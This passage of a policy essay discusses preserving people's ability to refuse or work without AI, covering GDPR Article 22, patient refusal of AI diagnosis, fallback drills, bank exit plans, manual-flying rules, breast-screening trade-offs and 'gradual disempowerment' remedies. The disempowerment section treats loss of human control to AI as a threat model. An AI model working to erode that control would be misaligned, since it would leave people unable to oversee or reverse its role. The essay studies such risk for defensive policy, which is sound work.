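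The more completely doctors defer to the program, the stronger the case for applying Article 22, but a patient who then demands human intervention will get it from one of those same doctors. If the doctors have lost the skill to judge the scan, nobody at the clinic can properly carry out the review the patient has a right to.

Lenders and clinics pay for meaningful review, so they have a reason to look for exceptions, and consent is the obvious one. A patient who needs treatment may feel unable to refuse consent, and van Kolfschooten points out that the GDPR, unlike the medical rules on informed consent, does not require the clinic to offer an alternative.

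The law may also change. The European Commission has proposed making automated decisions easier, according to the Austrian labour organisation AK Europa (2026). *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, reports that a draft compromise among the member states had apparently dropped the change to Article 22 by March 2026. The final law may still differ from that draft.

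### Whether a patient can refuse AI diagnosis

Neither of these laws gives patients a general right to refuse AI in their care. Patients can refuse treatment for any reason, but in Britain it is unclear whether they can stop a laboratory from using AI to analyse their tissue samples, according to *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*.

The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients should be able to withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning. They give three reasons. Physicians help patients work out what they value and act on it, AI systems can be biased and hard to understand, and a patient may reasonably worry about what widespread medical AI will do to society. The third reason is unusual because it doesn't concern the patient's own care. A patient could accept that a program reads scans better than her doctor and still refuse it because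 she wants doctors to keep the skill.

This argument would be hard to apply if hospitals had to decide which worries were reasonable, since they would end up judging patients' politics or religion. Basing the right on personal autonomy avoids that, because the patient then needs no good reason. But the right still needs limits. A doctor should not have to give useless or needlessly harmful care, and one patient's refusal should not use up so much money or staff time that others go without treatment.

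A blunter objection is that doctors should choose their own tools. In *Expectations and attitudes towards medical artificial intelligence*, a study of stroke care, one patient remarked that nobody asks patients whether a doctor may use a computer or what the doctor may read. The argument is persuasive for a program that searches medical journals, but less so for one that largely determines the diagnosis, because patients have a recognised interest in knowing who takes part in their care, as when a trainee performs part of an operation.

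Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, distinguish two requests a patient might make when refusing AI. She might ask the clinic to keep her data away from an AI system, which mainly requires the clinic not to do something. Or she might ask for an equally good service without AI, which requires staff, time and equipment. Temsah and colleagues take the first request very seriously but do not think a clinic must maintain a complete parallel service to meet the second. They also warn that doctors may lose the skills such a service would need, and that people who refuse AI could receive second-class care.

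Their position is fair to a hospital with a fixed budget, but if every hospital adopted it, patients could still have the right to refuse AI after the alternatives had disappeared. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, argues that refusal is meaningful only where a clinically reasonable alternative exists. A survey respondent in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* likewise said that without an equal option "it's not really a right that can be enacted". Yu adds that an unconscious patient cannot refuse, and that in an emergency there may be no time to offer the choice.

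Demand from patients who refuse AI probably won't be enough to keep human reading available. Suppose the clinic reads 20,000 scans a year and one patient in 200 asks for a human reading. Its ten doctors would each do ten unaided readings a year, far too few to keep up their skills. If 50 clinics sent these patients to one centre, it would have 5,000 scans a year, enough to keep a small team skilled and to train others. Patients would have to travel further, and somebody would have to pay for the centre, but no single clinic would lose business by running it.

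A second opinion would be cheaper, but it might not preserve human skill. Ploug and Holm (2022) say in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* that it need not come from a physician. Another AI system might catch the first one's mistake, but consulting it would not give doctors practice in diagnosis.

Two Swiss cantons have gone further by adding a right to "digital integrity", which includes a right to an offline life, to their constitutions. Voters approved it in Geneva in 2023 and Neuchâtel in 2024, with over 90% in favour both times. The right supports a claim to a staffed counter or a paper form when dealing with the canton, so it comes closer than Article 14 to protecting the alternative itself. Taxpayers fund these services, and the canton has no competitors that could win over its residents by cutting them. However, the right to live offline is not a right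 to refuse AI, because an official could still scan the paper form and have an AI assess it. There is also little evidence yet on whether the right keeps good offline services open, because it is so recent.

### Fallbacks, drills and exit plans

A fallback is a tested way of doing the work without the AI system. For the clinic, it would include enough trained doctors, a list of which patients to see first, and records that staff can open when the program is off. The clinic could test it by switching the program off for a day every three months. If its doctors can handle only half the usual number of patients without the program, the clinic would lose two days' work a year, or 0.8% of 250 working days. A one-day drill would miss problems that build up over weeks, such as exhaustion and a growing backlog, so the clinic would occasionally need a longer one.

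Drills also give managers the evidence they need when they consider refusing a system. If a clinic has worked without the program four times in the past year, its managers know roughly how much withdrawal would disrupt its work. Without that experience, they may assume that withdrawal is impossible. The drills have to be realistic, because a clinic that announces one months ahead and books hardly any patients that day will pass without learning much.

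Banks in the EU already have to do something similar. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to prepare exit plans for outside computer services that support their critical functions. They must test these plans and identify ways to move the work to another supplier or bring it in-house. The firms pay for this, but their EU competitors have to do the same, so a careful bank is at less of a disadvantage.

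Portable data makes leaving a supplier cheaper. Under another EU law, the Data Act, cloud providers must help customers move their data elsewhere, and from January 2027 they may not charge for switching. This shifts part of the cost of leaving from the customer to the supplier, though the customer still pays to retrain staff.

Exit plans and portable data mainly protect a customer's ability to refuse one supplier. A bank could satisfy the rules by arranging to replace one company's AI with another's, much as the Pentagon replaced Claude. To protect the ability to refuse AI altogether, regulators would have to require at least one drill in which the bank works without any comparable AI. Such a drill would cost more than a plan to change suppliers.

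### Manual flying as a precedent

Airlines have faced this problem for decades, because autopilots do most of the flying and pilots have to take over when something goes wrong. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often in suitable conditions. Since 2019 it has also required airline pilots to practise certain manoeuvres by hand in a simulator, including slow flight, departures and arrivals, and flying without a reliable speed reading. Airlines pay for the simulator time and presumably pass some of the cost on to passengers. No US airline can undercut another by skipping this training, because the FAA requires it of all of them.

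The evidence supports regular practice. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience. So a doctor with thirty years of experience might need practice as much as a junior one.

Practice at the controls may not be enough, however. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. Even pilots who rarely flew by hand could still handle the aircraft well. The pilots had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Those whose minds wandered more during automated flight tended to do worse at these tasks. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a clinic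 should test whether doctors notice a faulty program, as well as whether they can read scans without it.

It is harder to tell whether the rules themselves have worked. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2016 that the FAA lacked a good way to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand, so nobody could say whether its 2013 advice had changed much. Flying has become very safe over the same decades, but better aircraft, air traffic control and training in general all contributed.

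The precedent is also narrow. Manual flying lets a crew finish a flight safely after the automation fails, but it does not let an airline give up automation. Aircraft at normal cruising altitudes need automatic altitude control to fly as close together vertically as they now do. Aviation has therefore largely lost the ability to operate without automation for long periods, even though crews can still override it during a flight.

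### When working without AI costs lives

The strongest reason not to require clinicians to work without AI is that patients may die as a result. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women, Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that radiologists who used AI found cancer in 6.4 of every 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read each scan without AI. The AI group also needed 44% fewer readings. Finding more cancers does not save an equal number of lives, because some would never have become dangerous, but a clinic would still need a good reason to give up this gain.

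Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women a year and reads a fifth of their scans without AI to keep its doctors in practice. At the trial's rates, it would find about three fewer cancers a year than if it used AI on every scan. Suppose also that without this practice, its doctors would find only 4.0 cancers per 1,000 women when the AI was down. In an outage lasting a whole year, doctors who had kept in practice would find ten more cancers. The AI would have to be down more than a fifth of the time for the practice to increase the number of cancers found overall. Few clinics would keep such an unreliable program, so outages alone could not justify reading these scans without AI.

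Doctors can practise reading scans unaided without withholding the AI's help from any patient. The clinic could have them read a fifth of the scans and record their conclusions before the program checks them. This would take more of the doctors' time, but the clinic would miss few, if any, extra cancers. Doctors might look less carefully if they knew that a check would follow, so the clinic should score their first readings separately. Doctors could also practise on old scans whose results are known, much as pilots practise in simulators.

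Full drills are harder to defend because they slow the whole clinic down, but managers can run them on days with few urgent cases and have the program check the scans that evening. The objection is still strong against keeping AI out of medicine permanently to preserve human skill. It is much weaker against rules that keep doctors in practice, because deaths from a widespread AI failure, or from a faulty program that no doctor could recognise or replace, would also count.

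### Measuring and limiting AI's influence

A clinic that pays to keep refusal possible may still lose patients to cheaper rivals, so preserving that option often depends on collective action. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) proposes several kinds of society-wide remedy.

Governments could start by tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how much of what people read and watch comes from AI. Increasingly complex legislation could be a warning that people no longer understand their own laws. These figures would help people notice a loss of influence but not judge whether it was reversible, since a country could use AI for half its work and still have good fallbacks. Drill results would be a useful addition because they would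 indicate how much each hospital, bank or ministry could still do without AI.

Kulveit and colleagues also propose limiting AI's influence directly. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI's ownership of assets, and tax the income AI generates to support people and subsidise human participation in important sectors. The last proposal could solve the careful clinic's problem. In the earlier example, a clinic with the improved program produced 95 points of value a year, or 90 if its doctors did a fifth of their work unaided. Suppose the government charged every clinic 6 points and refunded the money to those whose doctors kept doing that unaided work. A careful clinic would end up with 90 and a careless one with 89, so competition would favour the careful clinic. Inspectors would have to test the doctors' unaided reading, since a clinic could otherwise claim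 the refund without doing the work.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the more value such a limit sacrifices, the more companies gain by evading it. They add that if only some countries adopt limits, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have the least influence. They therefore expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, and they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

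Stopgaps can still be worth having, since a rule that holds for ten years gives people that long to train staff and agree on something better. The small clinic levy may also last longer than a ban on AI diagnosis would, because clinics keep most of the program's benefit and so have less reason to cheat.

Other proposals to strengthen people's influence include faster and more representative democratic procedures, better tools for forecasting and collective bargaining, and requirements that people be able to understand what AI systems produce in fields such as law. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest AI delegates that would argue for people's interests and keep up with AI-run institutions. A delegate could help a patients' group challenge a well-funded supplier. But if people could oppose AI only through their delegates, they would depend on AI for their ability to oppose it. A group that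 used delegates would therefore need some members who could still check the delegates' arguments and make the case themselves.

None of these proposals has a record of success against a technology that people like.

### Collingridge's dilemma and reversible choices

Timing makes all of these measures harder. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. He noted that an early British commission on the motor car thought its most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. By the time people know the harm, other things depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

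Collingridge advised people to assume they would make mistakes and to prefer choices they could correct quickly and cheaply, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve this problem. A clinic that followed his advice would sign short contracts, adopt the program for one kind of scan at a time, and keep its senior radiologists until they had trained successors. This flexibility would cost the clinic money every year that the program worked well, and a rival that committed fully might offer lower prices. Regulators could reduce that disadvantage by requiring every clinic that uses the program to take these precautions.

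Hospitals will go on buying AI systems and rearranging their staff around them until the EU's postponed rules take effect in August 2028. The delay matters because a requirement to keep human readers would cost a hospital little if it still employed them, but a great deal if it had to hire and train new ones.

Keeping a decision reversible is not always the best choice. If a new program saved many lives only when a hospital rebuilt its whole service around it, keeping the old service might do more harm than good. Collingridge's advice also depends on someone eventually noticing a mistake, which is less likely when a system seems beneficial.

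A regulator could deal with this by licensing AI for a limited period. Permission to use the clinic's program might expire after five years unless the clinic showed, through recent drills, that its patients would still get acceptable care without it. Those who wanted to keep using the program would have to justify it, and the review would happen even without a scandal. But if every clinic failed its drills at once, the regulator could hardly close them all and would probably renew the licences. The drills would therefore have to begin in the first year, while the clinics could still pass.
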